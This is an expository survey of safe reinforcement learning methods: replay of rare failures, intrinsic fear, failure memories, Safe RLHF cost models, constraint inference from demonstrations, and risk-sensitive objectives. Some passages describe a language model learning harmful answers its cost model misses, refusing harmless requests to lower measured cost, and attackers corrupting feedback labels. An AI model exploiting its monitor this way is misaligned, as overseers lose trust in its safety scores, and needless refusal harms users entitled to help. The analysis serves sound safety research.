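Here pᵢ is the size of the error plus a tiny constant, so even a perfectly predicted transition has some chance of selection. The exponent α sets how strongly errors affect selection, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. New transitions get the highest priority in the buffer so that training uses them at least once.

Suppose the error is 1 for each of the 50 falls and 0.01 for every other transition. With α = 0.6, a value that Schaul and colleagues used, each fall is about 16 times as likely to enter a batch as any other transition. The chance that a batch of 32 contains a fall then rises from 0.16 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

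Drawing falls more often also makes them look more common than they are. On the delivery robot's ramp, one run in twenty ends in a fall and the average return is 4.25. If training sees each fall 16 times as often as each clean run, falls make up 46 per cent of its data and the estimated return drops to about −1.9. To correct this, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by an importance-sampling weight:

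(1 / (N · P(i)))^β

N is the number of stored transitions, and β rises from 0.4 to 1 during training. At β = 1 the correction is complete. In the buffer with 50 falls, training then draws each fall 16 times as often but gives each draw a sixteenth of the effect, so falls have no more total influence than under uniform sampling. Drawing them more often still helps in practice, because many small updates disturb a network less than a few large ones.

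A designer who cares about safety might want to keep some of the bias. *Replay For Safety* (2021) skews the sampling so that Q-learning learns a safe policy, and demonstrates this in two small grid worlds.

Prioritised replay does little to prevent forgetting because it ranks transitions by prediction error, not harm. Once the network predicts a fall correctly, the error shrinks and the fall is no more likely to be replayed than any other well-predicted transition. If the network's estimate later becomes less accurate, the stored priority stays low, because the method recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. Schaul and colleagues note that a transition with a low error may effectively never be replayed before it leaves the buffer.

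Schaul and colleagues designed prioritised replay to speed up learning, and their motivating example was a rare success among many failures. Adding it to DQN improved scores on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised the median score from 48 to 106 per cent of human level. With a stronger baseline, it raised the median from 111 to 128 per cent across 57 games. These scores don't measure accidents. In a side experiment closer to the problem of rare failures, they removed 99 per cent of the training examples for five of the ten handwritten digits. Prioritised sampling came close to the accuracy achieved by identifying the rare digits in advance and giving their errors 100 times the weight. But the rare digits stayed in the dataset throughout training, whereas a replay buffer eventually discards failures such as falls.

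Lipton and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, sampling catastrophic states more often when training the Q-network. They report that this did no better than an ordinary DQN, though they give no figures. They suspected that the agent also needs to learn about the states leading up to a catastrophe. One possible explanation is that Q-learning values a state by its best available action, so replaying a catastrophe more often does not lower the value of approaching it while a safe action is still available.

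### Separate buffers for failures

A separate buffer guarantees that failures stay in the training data. Schaul and colleagues mention that Narasimhan and colleagues had sorted transitions in 2015 by whether the reward was positive or negative and replayed a fixed fraction of each.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a safety critic, a kind of network that can block dangerous actions, on data from two buffers. One buffer holds safe transitions, the other holds transitions that contain or lead to a violation, and every batch takes a fixed proportion from each. The stated purpose is to prevent forgetting. Violations become rarer as the policy improves, so a predictor trained on recent data would stop recognising earlier failures.

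Keeping failures in a separate buffer lets an agent train on each one far more often. If half of each batch of 32 comes from a buffer of 50 failures, a given failure appears in about one batch in three. If the whole batch is drawn uniformly from a buffer of a million transitions, it appears in about one batch in 31,250. However, a network can memorise so few examples, and adding more helps only if they differ from one another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) reports that the failures in a SAC agent's replay buffer tended to be similar, so the researchers added a million transitions from random actions to the million from SAC.

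It is less clear how long a failure should stay in the buffer. Old failures protect against forgetting, but they may come from situations that the current policy no longer reaches. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps each state is from an unsafe one. For algorithms such as PPO that learn only from their current policy's experience, it discards samples from older policies to keep the data relevant. Agents were safer during training and learned faster with this model than without it. But discarding old samples also removes the record of any failure the agent has avoided for long enough.

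### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues kept the failures permanently and used them to train their danger predictor. They called the method intrinsic fear and developed it between 2016 and 2018. It requires someone, or some program, to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent acts like an ordinary DQN and stores its transitions in a replay buffer.
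2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
3. After every step, the program trains the danger predictor F on a batch of states, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0.
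4. The program also trains the Q-network on an ordinary batch from the replay buffer, but subtracts the predicted danger of the next state from the target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − wF(s′)

If the episode ends at s′, the target is r − w, where the weight w is the fear factor. The designer chooses w and raises it gradually from zero, because Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable this way.

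If w = 0.5 and the predicted danger of state s′ is 0.4, the target for any action that leads to s′ drops by 0.2. It drops even if the agent can still choose a safe action from s′, which is the case where replaying falls may not help.

Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability that a catastrophe is coming, but training on balanced batches inflates it. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a tilted camera view is ten times as common in dangerous states as in safe ones. A predictor trained on equal numbers of each will estimate the danger of a tilted view at about 91 per cent, when the true figure is about 1 per cent. The output can still rank states by danger, but the size of the penalty depends on the mix of states in the batches as well as on the risk.

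### How much reward the penalty can cost

The fear penalty, unlike a hint of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), can change which policy is best. It can therefore deter an agent from a harm that the original reward favours, but also from useful behaviour. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the second effect.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then the policy that is best under the penalty earns on average at most wε less per step than the best policy for the original task.

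This follows because the penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most wε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as well as the original policy does with the penalty applied, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

With w = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With w = 40, which Lipton and colleagues used in one experiment, the limit rises to 0.4 for the same ε and to 1 for ε = 0.025. Average reward cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that last pair of values.

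The assumption of a small ε fails when doing the task well means working close to danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that receives more reward for a closer shave. If the best policy spends 30 per cent of its time in danger states, the limit at w = 0.5 is 0.15 per step. A larger fear radius raises the limit because it labels more states as dangerous.

The theorem limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes, and it applies only to an agent that finds the best policy under the penalty.

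A second theorem covers a predictor that makes mistakes. The loss from those mistakes shrinks in proportion to w/N, where N is the number of the predictor's training examples, but the proof multiplies w/N by 3,200 and by a measure of the predictor's complexity. With w = 0.5 and a complexity of 100, the predictor needs more than 160,000 examples before the guarantee is informative, and neural networks are usually far more complex. Because catastrophes are meant to be rare, the theorem offers reassurance only about the long run, at best.

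### Experiments with intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest near the right edge, but a player who goes past either edge falls and the episode ends. The player can solve the game with a simple rule, moving right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it ended up always moving right.

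With a fear radius of 5 and w = 40, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling within 14 runs. This shows that, in a game with one state variable and two actions, a danger predictor can stop the failure it was designed to prevent.

In Cart-Pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The DQN eventually had catastrophes at a constant rate. With intrinsic fear and a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the unsuccessful runs, the predictor gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful ones, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20, and the agents with intrinsic fear did far better than the DQN.

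They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and w = 0.5. In Asteroids, the intrinsic-fear agents earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than the DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the intrinsic-fear agent learned quickly. The DQN never learned a good policy that it could forget, so this result is better evidence about exploration than about forgetting.

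In Seaquest, reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted catastrophes in exchange for points. A fixed w allows this because enough reward can outweigh the penalty for danger.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces this fixed penalty weight with a multiplier that training adjusts to keep average predicted fear within a limit chosen by the designer. It also gives transitions that end in an unsafe state a large negative target, so that short-term reward cannot compensate for them. The limit applies to predicted fear rather than to accidents, so a car whose predictor has forgotten a danger can stay within the limit and still crash.

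### Fear conditioning from a few examples

Intrinsic fear requires the agent to suffer some catastrophes first. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by giving the agent examples of catastrophes in advance. They used Sidewalk, a simulated task in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and must walk to a goal without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ends the episode but carries no penalty, so the agent can't tell from the reward that this was a mistake.

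The researchers recorded 38 short sequences that approached the street and 38 that did not. They used these to train a network with an external memory, which compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences. When the similarity to a dangerous approach passes a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. The researchers trained PPO agents for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps and averaged the results over five runs. An earlier version of the method matched single images instead of sequences.

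| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single images | 60.8 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Agents with low or middle thresholds survived longer than PPO alone, so 38 examples were enough to produce some avoidance. At the highest threshold, episodes were shorter than with no fear. The agent's average task reward was close to zero at every threshold, although Sanchez and colleagues present it as able to solve such environments. An earlier method that started from a known optimal policy averaged 0.769.

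A learned penalty can encourage the failure it is meant to prevent. The single-image version penalised agents about 0.49 per step wherever they went, so they learned to walk into the street because ending the episode was the quickest way to stop the penalty.

### Episodic memories of failure

In episodic control, the agent stores influential experiences and looks up similar ones when it has to act or estimate a value. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) traces the approach to work from 2016 and 2017 that stored compressed states and past experience in a searchable memory. Those early methods mostly retrieved successes, but newer ones store and look up harmful experiences in the same way.

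*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a memory of unsafe states to correct a cost critic. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, training favours the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic has made an error. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates averages 9, which is below the true cost. Gao and colleagues compared predicted costs with averages over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in both CPO and the PID multiplier method.

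Their method, called MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost. For each new state it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra cost:

√(Σ K), where K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

Ten exact matches give an extra cost of about 3.2 before rescaling, and ten states at a distance of 0.1 give about 0.95. The method adds this extra cost to the measured cost when it trains the critic. If the critic begins to overestimate, the method reduces the extra cost.

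Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four simulated running robots, with a budget of 25, six seeds and ten million steps per run. MICE had fewer violations than the PID multiplier and other baselines, with similar or higher reward, and on the running robots it stayed within the budget throughout training. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and the constant of 5 produced more violations than the constant of 3. The benefit therefore came from tying the extra cost to where harm had happened, not just from raising the cost everywhere.

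However, MICE does little to prevent forgetting. Its memory holds only the unsafe states that the policy visited in the previous round of training, which keeps the memory relevant to the agent's current behavior. If the agent visits no unsafe states for a whole round, it has none to compare new states with in the next round. MICE also reduces the extra cost as training goes on, so that the critic can settle on the true cost.

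Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, lets the memory choose actions directly. When a robot falls or collides, the method stores the last steps of the episode. A network learns to place similar states and actions close together and to estimate their risk from the return that followed. At each later step, the policy proposes five or ten actions. The method retrieves the worst outcomes from similar states and picks the action with the best score:

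score = distance from the remembered failures − weight × estimated risk

Agents with this memory needed 33 per cent less experience on average across four simulated robots and three learning algorithms, by Miao's measure of sample efficiency. The gains ranged from 2 per cent, for PPO on a humanoid robot, to 62 per cent, for SAC on a two-legged walker. With CrossQ, a recent algorithm, the humanoid's episodes between training steps 200,000 and 300,000 lasted an average of 829 steps with the memory and 431 without it, out of a possible 1,000. The humanoid therefore went through about 120 episodes instead of 230 in those 100,000 steps, so it probably fell much less often. Miao measured the early stage of training, when failures are common, and did not test whether the memory still prevents falls after a long period without any.

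Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, separates the effect of sensing bodily damage, called nociception, from the effect of remembering it. In the main simulation, the agents are 2,000 floor layers whose knees wear out at different rates. An agent cannot observe its rate, and its weights stay fixed for its whole working life. It divides its time between kinds of work that differ in pay and discomfort, and keeps its total discomfort below a limit. It feels the discomfort of a kind of work only while doing it, so an agent without memory switches to something else when its knee hurts and goes back to the harmful work when the signal fades.

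Without the harm signal, working life ended at an average age of 55.2. Sensing harm extended it by only one year, while both sensing and remembering harm extended it to 59.6. Avoiding harmful work from the first day extended it further, to 61.5, but lowered career output from 36.1 to 34.4. The benefit of remembering harm depends on the task. In a second simulation, sensing harm kept a care robot in service for 323 months instead of 51, but remembering the harm reduced its service by 34 months.

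## Cost functions learned from people's judgements and demonstrations

The methods described so far need a signal for each harm, such as a contact sensor's reading, a lost life in a game or a fall detected by a program. No sensor detects that a chatbot's answer would help a poisoner or that a car pulled out too sharply. People often recognise such harms without being able to write a rule for them. Researchers therefore train a cost model, a network that predicts cost, on people's judgements, or infer the cost from what experts avoid.

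### Fitting a cost to comparisons

Two people who score harm from 0 to 100 may use the scale differently, so researchers usually ask which of two outputs is more harmful. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the answers into numbers. It assumes that the chance of a person judging output A more harmful than output B depends only on the difference between their costs:

P(A judged worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

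Equal costs give a 50 per cent chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

Adding 100 to every cost would leave all these probabilities unchanged, but it would put every agent over its budget. Comparisons alone therefore can't show where the limit lies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) solved this by also asking people to label each output as safe or harmful. It treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary output on the boundary between safe and harmful, which has a cost of zero. A cost of 2 then also means an 88 per cent chance that a person would label the output harmful.

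### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Paid raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per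 cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety rankings and labels. They then trained the language model with PPO, weighting the cost by a multiplier that rose while the average cost was over the limit. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that this is hard to enforce with neural networks because the constraint applies to every possible response. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin.

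Limiting the average cost is a weaker safeguard with learned costs than with crash counts, because a learned cost can be negative. If nine answers have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1. This meets a limit of zero, even though the cost model gives the tenth answer a probability of harm close to 1.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and repeated the process three times. From the second round they added red-teaming, in which people look for prompts that make the model produce harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons between the two. The evaluation covered only single questions, and the same team wrote some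 of the test prompts and organised the labelling.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. They tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

### Constrained training of language models since 2025

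Researchers have since tried to strengthen the guarantee or simplify the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no probability that the trained model will meet its constraint, and adds a statistical guarantee that it will do so with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. The paper also describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the labelled answers. Simpler methods are attractive because Safe RLHF trains three models, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. *BSO* (2026) lists several other direct methods, many of which need extra training stages, extra models or relabelled data. *Certifiable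 Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

Experiments in this area often use small models. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Safe RLHF won 76.5 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness, and plain PPO won 60.7 per cent. A modified cost model raised the harmlessness figure to 82.1 per cent and slightly improved helpfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters.

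That last experiment still took its harm signal from the combined cost model that Dai and colleagues released in 2023. In their own tests, the model correctly ranked 70.4 per cent of pairs and correctly classified 85.8 per cent of answers as safe or harmful. When researchers reuse it for both training and evaluation, its mistakes affect both, so a low measured cost may overstate how safe the new model is.

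### Correct rankings and wrong averages

A cost model can rank every output correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an output whose cost is 5 higher than another's has a 99.3 per cent chance of being judged worse, and one whose cost is 50 higher has a chance of almost exactly 100 per cent. Comparisons therefore give little information about whether the worse of two outputs was moderately bad or disastrous. If the model sets the worst costs too low, its predicted average will also be too low, and the agent can exceed its real budget while appearing to meet it.

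Li and colleagues argue that this happens often in robotics, because one collision tends to lead to others and a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. They compared four methods on simulated robots, using five random seeds. The first had access to the true cost, and the second used the standard comparison model from Safe RLHF. The third, an earlier method called RLSF, learned a yes-or-no cost from people's judgements of short segments. The fourth was their own method, PbCRL. The table gives the true cost after training.

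| Task | Limit | True cost available | Standard comparison model | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

The standard model led to violations on all three tasks. RLSF kept costs low but lost most of the reward. On Goal, it earned 5.78, compared with 23.50 for the agent with the true cost. Li and colleagues think RLSF probably overestimated cost.

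The standard loss pushes the cost of a harmful run above zero, while PbCRL pushes it above a positive number δ, which spreads out the high costs. Setting δ to 1 worked well on Goal and Push, but setting it to 2 made the agent too cautious. PbCRL therefore adjusts δ during training by comparing the share of runs that the cost model classifies as unsafe with the share that people label unsafe. This corrects how often violations are predicted, but it doesn't measure how severe each one is.

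### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from recordings of experts who complete a task safely and, usually, a known reward. It needs no judgements of harm. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version that alternates between two steps. One trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the experts visit, and the classifier becomes the new constraint.

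Suppose experts drive delivery robots around a flower bed, and the learner takes a shortcut through it. The classifier marks the flower bed as costly. It does the same for each new shortcut the learner finds that the experts avoided, until the learner's routes resemble theirs.

The main difficulty is the identification problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of reward and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. For example, an expert may stay out of a room because it is forbidden or because there is no reason to go in. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. If experts walk around a flower bed when a shortcut across it would have earned more reward, this method marks the flower bed as forbidden. It leaves the room open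 because the experts had nothing to gain by going in. A robot that later has a parcel for that room will go in, even if the experts knew it was forbidden.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, which earn rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule that allows the second action at most 75 per cent of the time. The expert values some randomness as well as reward, so it would choose the second action about 88 per cent of the time without the rule and exactly 75 per cent with it. It would also choose that action 75 per cent of the time if the rule applied and the second reward were 200, or if there were no rule and the second reward were about 1.1. More recordings of this expert would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour.

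*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that, even when the reward is known, its method would learn constraints that make an expert's mistakes look optimal. For example, if the expert overlooked a safe shortcut, a robot would learn that the shortcut is forbidden.

Even with good demonstrations, the learned constraint may differ from the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that learning constraints from demonstrations recovers the states from which failure has become unavoidable, as well as the failures themselves. For example, a robot moving fast towards a staircase may be unable to stop in time once it is two metres from the edge, so experts avoid that state too. The learned constraint is useful for the same robot, but a lighter one with better brakes could pass through that state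 safely.

### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer constraints from safe demonstrations alone, whereas many other methods let the learner explore or use recordings that may contain violations. They train a model to predict how the robot moves. Starting from a state in a demonstration, they add small random changes to the expert's next few actions and use the model to simulate the result. If the altered path has a higher total reward than the expert's, counting the reward expected after the path ends, they train a constraint network to mark the altered path as unsafe.

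A perfect expert would have taken a better path if it had been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a path must break the constraint at some step if the expert is optimal and the reward, the simulated movement and the estimate of later reward are all correct. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. The proof also doesn't show which step breaks the constraint, so training raises the average predicted cost along the whole path.

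In four simulated mazes, the new method's predicted unsafe regions had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones (the area they shared divided by the total area either covered). The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received possibly unsafe recordings. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by between 35 and 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violating steps fell from 82 in 1,000 to 15, and reward rose slightly. The learned maps still had dangerous gaps. In the maze with a round obstacle, robots spent 8 per cent of their time in the unsafe region, while a planner with the true map spent none there.

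In a simpler test, the researchers knew that the constraint was a boundary and had to find only its position. The true boundary was at −3. From one demonstration per robot, they estimated it at −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The second robot's demonstration was further from optimal, which is consistent with the theory's dependence on a good expert.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and estimated safety in the Q-value itself. The agent can favour a promising path even if some of its steps may be unsafe. It therefore doesn't treat every departure from the demonstrations as forbidden, but it takes more risk.

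### Noisy and corrupted labels

If raters agree on safety only two-thirds of the time, some of their labels must be wrong or reflect different standards. Random errors make differences in cost look smaller. Suppose output A costs 2 more than output B, so people should judge A worse 88 per cent of the time. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the figure drops to about 80 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.4. A true difference of 6 shrinks to about 2.2. Noise therefore reduces estimates of the largest harms most, adding to the underestimation that Li and colleagues found. Their method assumes consistent feedback without noise.

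Someone may also corrupt labels deliberately. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who sees each correct label and can flip up to C of them. Its method learns a reward rather than a separate cost and aims to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. A false label does the most damage when the comparison involves features about which the agent has little data, so the method gives such comparisons less weight before receiving their labels.

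Ni and Lai bound the regret of an agent that focuses on the worst fraction α of runs, where regret is its total shortfall compared with the best policy. The part of the bound due to flipped labels grows with C/α, where C is the amount of flipping, and the main part, due to ordinary uncertainty, grows with 1/√α. Focusing on the worst fifth of runs instead of all of them multiplies the first part by 5 and the second by about 2.2. An agent that pays more attention to rare disasters is therefore more vulnerable to false feedback about them.

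The proof assumes that planning is perfect, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people's choices follow a known formula, and that the agent is given an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. In a small synthetic problem with 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped labels, the weighting roughly halved regret compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that did not account for the attack sometimes did even better, but with 80 flipped labels, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true one in every trial.

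### Costs that generalise too widely or too narrowly

A cost model must score outputs that nobody labelled. If it associates the word "kill" with harm, it may penalise an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program. The language model can then reduce its measured cost by refusing harmless requests. The reward model counteracts this only if the training prompts include enough of these requests and it gives the refusals low scores for helpfulness.

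Measuring harm alone doesn't reveal needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) therefore reports both how often attacks with harmful prompts succeed and how often the model refuses harmless ones, including school mathematics problems and database queries.

A cost model can also make the opposite error and fail to penalise new kinds of harm. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful answers fell from 95.6 per cent in the first round to 84.5 per cent in the second, after red-teaming added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The two figures come from different data, so harder cases probably explain much of the drop. Training the agent also changes which outputs the cost model has to judge. When Li and colleagues stopped collecting labels after the cost model's initial training, the robot's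 true cost on the Goal task rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the limit of 20.

### Policies that exploit the cost model

Training also steers the policy towards the cost model's mistakes. Suppose a language model gives 1,000 different harmful answers equally often, and the cost model wrongly rates ten of them as safe. At first, the cost model detects 99 per cent of the harmful answers. The penalty makes the other 990 rarer but doesn't apply to those ten, which training may make more common if the reward model rates them as helpful. Eventually, the cost model may miss all the harmful answers that remain. Penalising detected behaviour may therefore lead an agent to learn a version that the detector misses, rather than stop the behaviour.

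The multiplier can make this worse, because it falls once harmful answers that the cost model misses bring the measured cost below the limit. This weakens the penalty for harms that the cost model does recognise. Testing the policy with the same cost model can't reveal the problem, but fresh human labels can, though only if the raters notice the harm.

### Safe training with human feedback

Methods that use a multiplier can exceed the limit during training, even when the cost is accurate. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves only that two such algorithms eventually converge to an optimal policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, requires every policy used in training to meet the constraints. It also avoids learned reward and cost models,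 partly because policies can exploit them.

Raters judge whether the current policy's answers are acceptable, and the algorithm uses their judgements to estimate how far the policy is from each limit. It then changes the policy's parameters slightly in random directions, and raters compare the new answers with the old ones to show which changes help. For each limit, the objective has an added term, the logarithm of the remaining distance. As that distance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithm becomes ten times as steep, so it pushes the policy back more strongly. The algorithm also restricts each update so that it uses up at most half of the remaining distance.

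Chen and colleagues prove that all policies stay within the limits with high probability, including the slightly altered ones, if several conditions hold:

- The starting policy meets every constraint with some room to spare.
- The algorithm knows how quickly changes to the parameters can affect helpfulness and harm.
- Raters' answers follow a known formula, such as the Bradley–Terry model, with independent random errors.
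- Two policies can generate answers from the same random seed, which makes comparisons between them less noisy.
- Near a limit, some change to the parameters moves the policy away from all the limits it is close to.

The guarantee covers only average harm, and it requires a great deal of feedback. The number of judgements needed includes a term that grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies that term by 256. Another term grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters.

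Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, but trained only eight added parameters. They simulated the raters with the 2023 reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Each update used 262,144 simulated safety judgements, or about 79 million over 300 updates, not counting the comparisons. No policy exceeded the limit in three runs, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. An algorithm with a multiplier reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies exceeded the limit. Its policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86, so a developer who could discard the unsafe policies before use might prefer the multiplier.

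## Objectives that weigh bad outcomes more heavily, and the running record they need

A limit on average harm still allows rare disasters. To address this, a designer can change the objective so that an agent's worst runs count for more than they would in a plain average. Some of these objectives work properly only if the agent keeps a running total of its losses, because the best next action can depend on how much it has already lost in the episode.

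### Scoring a risky return

The delivery robot's corridor always returns 4. Its ramp returns 5, except on the one run in 20 when the robot falls, which returns −10. Suppose there is also a second, steep ramp, where the robot falls on only one run in 200 but each fall returns −145. The table shows how several objectives score the three routes.

| Objective | Corridor | Ramp | Steep ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
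| Average return | 4 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Mean-variance, k = 0.02 | 4 | 4.04 | 2.01 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 4 | 4.19 | 3.27 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | 4 | 3.40 | −92.0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 4 | −10 | −70 |

The mean-variance objective is the average return minus k times the variance, which is the average squared distance of returns from their mean. With k = 0.02, the robot still takes the ordinary ramp but avoids the steep one. The objective also penalizes unusually high returns, because they increase the variance. Suppose a new corridor returned 4 on most runs and 104 on one run in a hundred. It would never be worse than the old one, but it would score only 3.02, so the robot would refuse it.

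Exponential utility avoids this problem. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula, in which G is the return and E stands for the average over runs:

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

As β approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary average. A negative β gives bad returns extra weight, which grows exponentially with the size of the loss, so the score is very sensitive to β. At β = −0.1, the steep ramp scores −92, although the robot falls there only once in 200 runs. Bastani and colleagues call these objectives a narrow family that is not widely used in practice.

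Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of runs. On the ordinary ramp, the worst 5 per cent of runs are all falls. On the steep ramp, only a tenth of the worst 5 per cent are falls, but they are so bad that the average is −10, the same as on the ordinary ramp. CVaR weights all runs in the tail equally, so it is risk-neutral there. A designer who wants the robot to distinguish between the two ramps has to choose a smaller α.

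The return at the edge of the tail is the value at risk (VaR). At α = 0.1 it is 5 for both ramps, because fewer than a tenth of runs end in a fall. An agent that maximised VaR at that level would ignore falls completely, which is why researchers concerned with safety usually prefer CVaR. The two are linked by a formula that many of the learning methods use:

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[max(0, b − G)] / α }

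Here b is a threshold, and the second term is the average shortfall below it, divided by α. The best b is the VaR, which is 5 for the ordinary ramp at α = 0.1. The average shortfall is then 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, so CVaR is 5 − 0.75/0.1 = −2.5.

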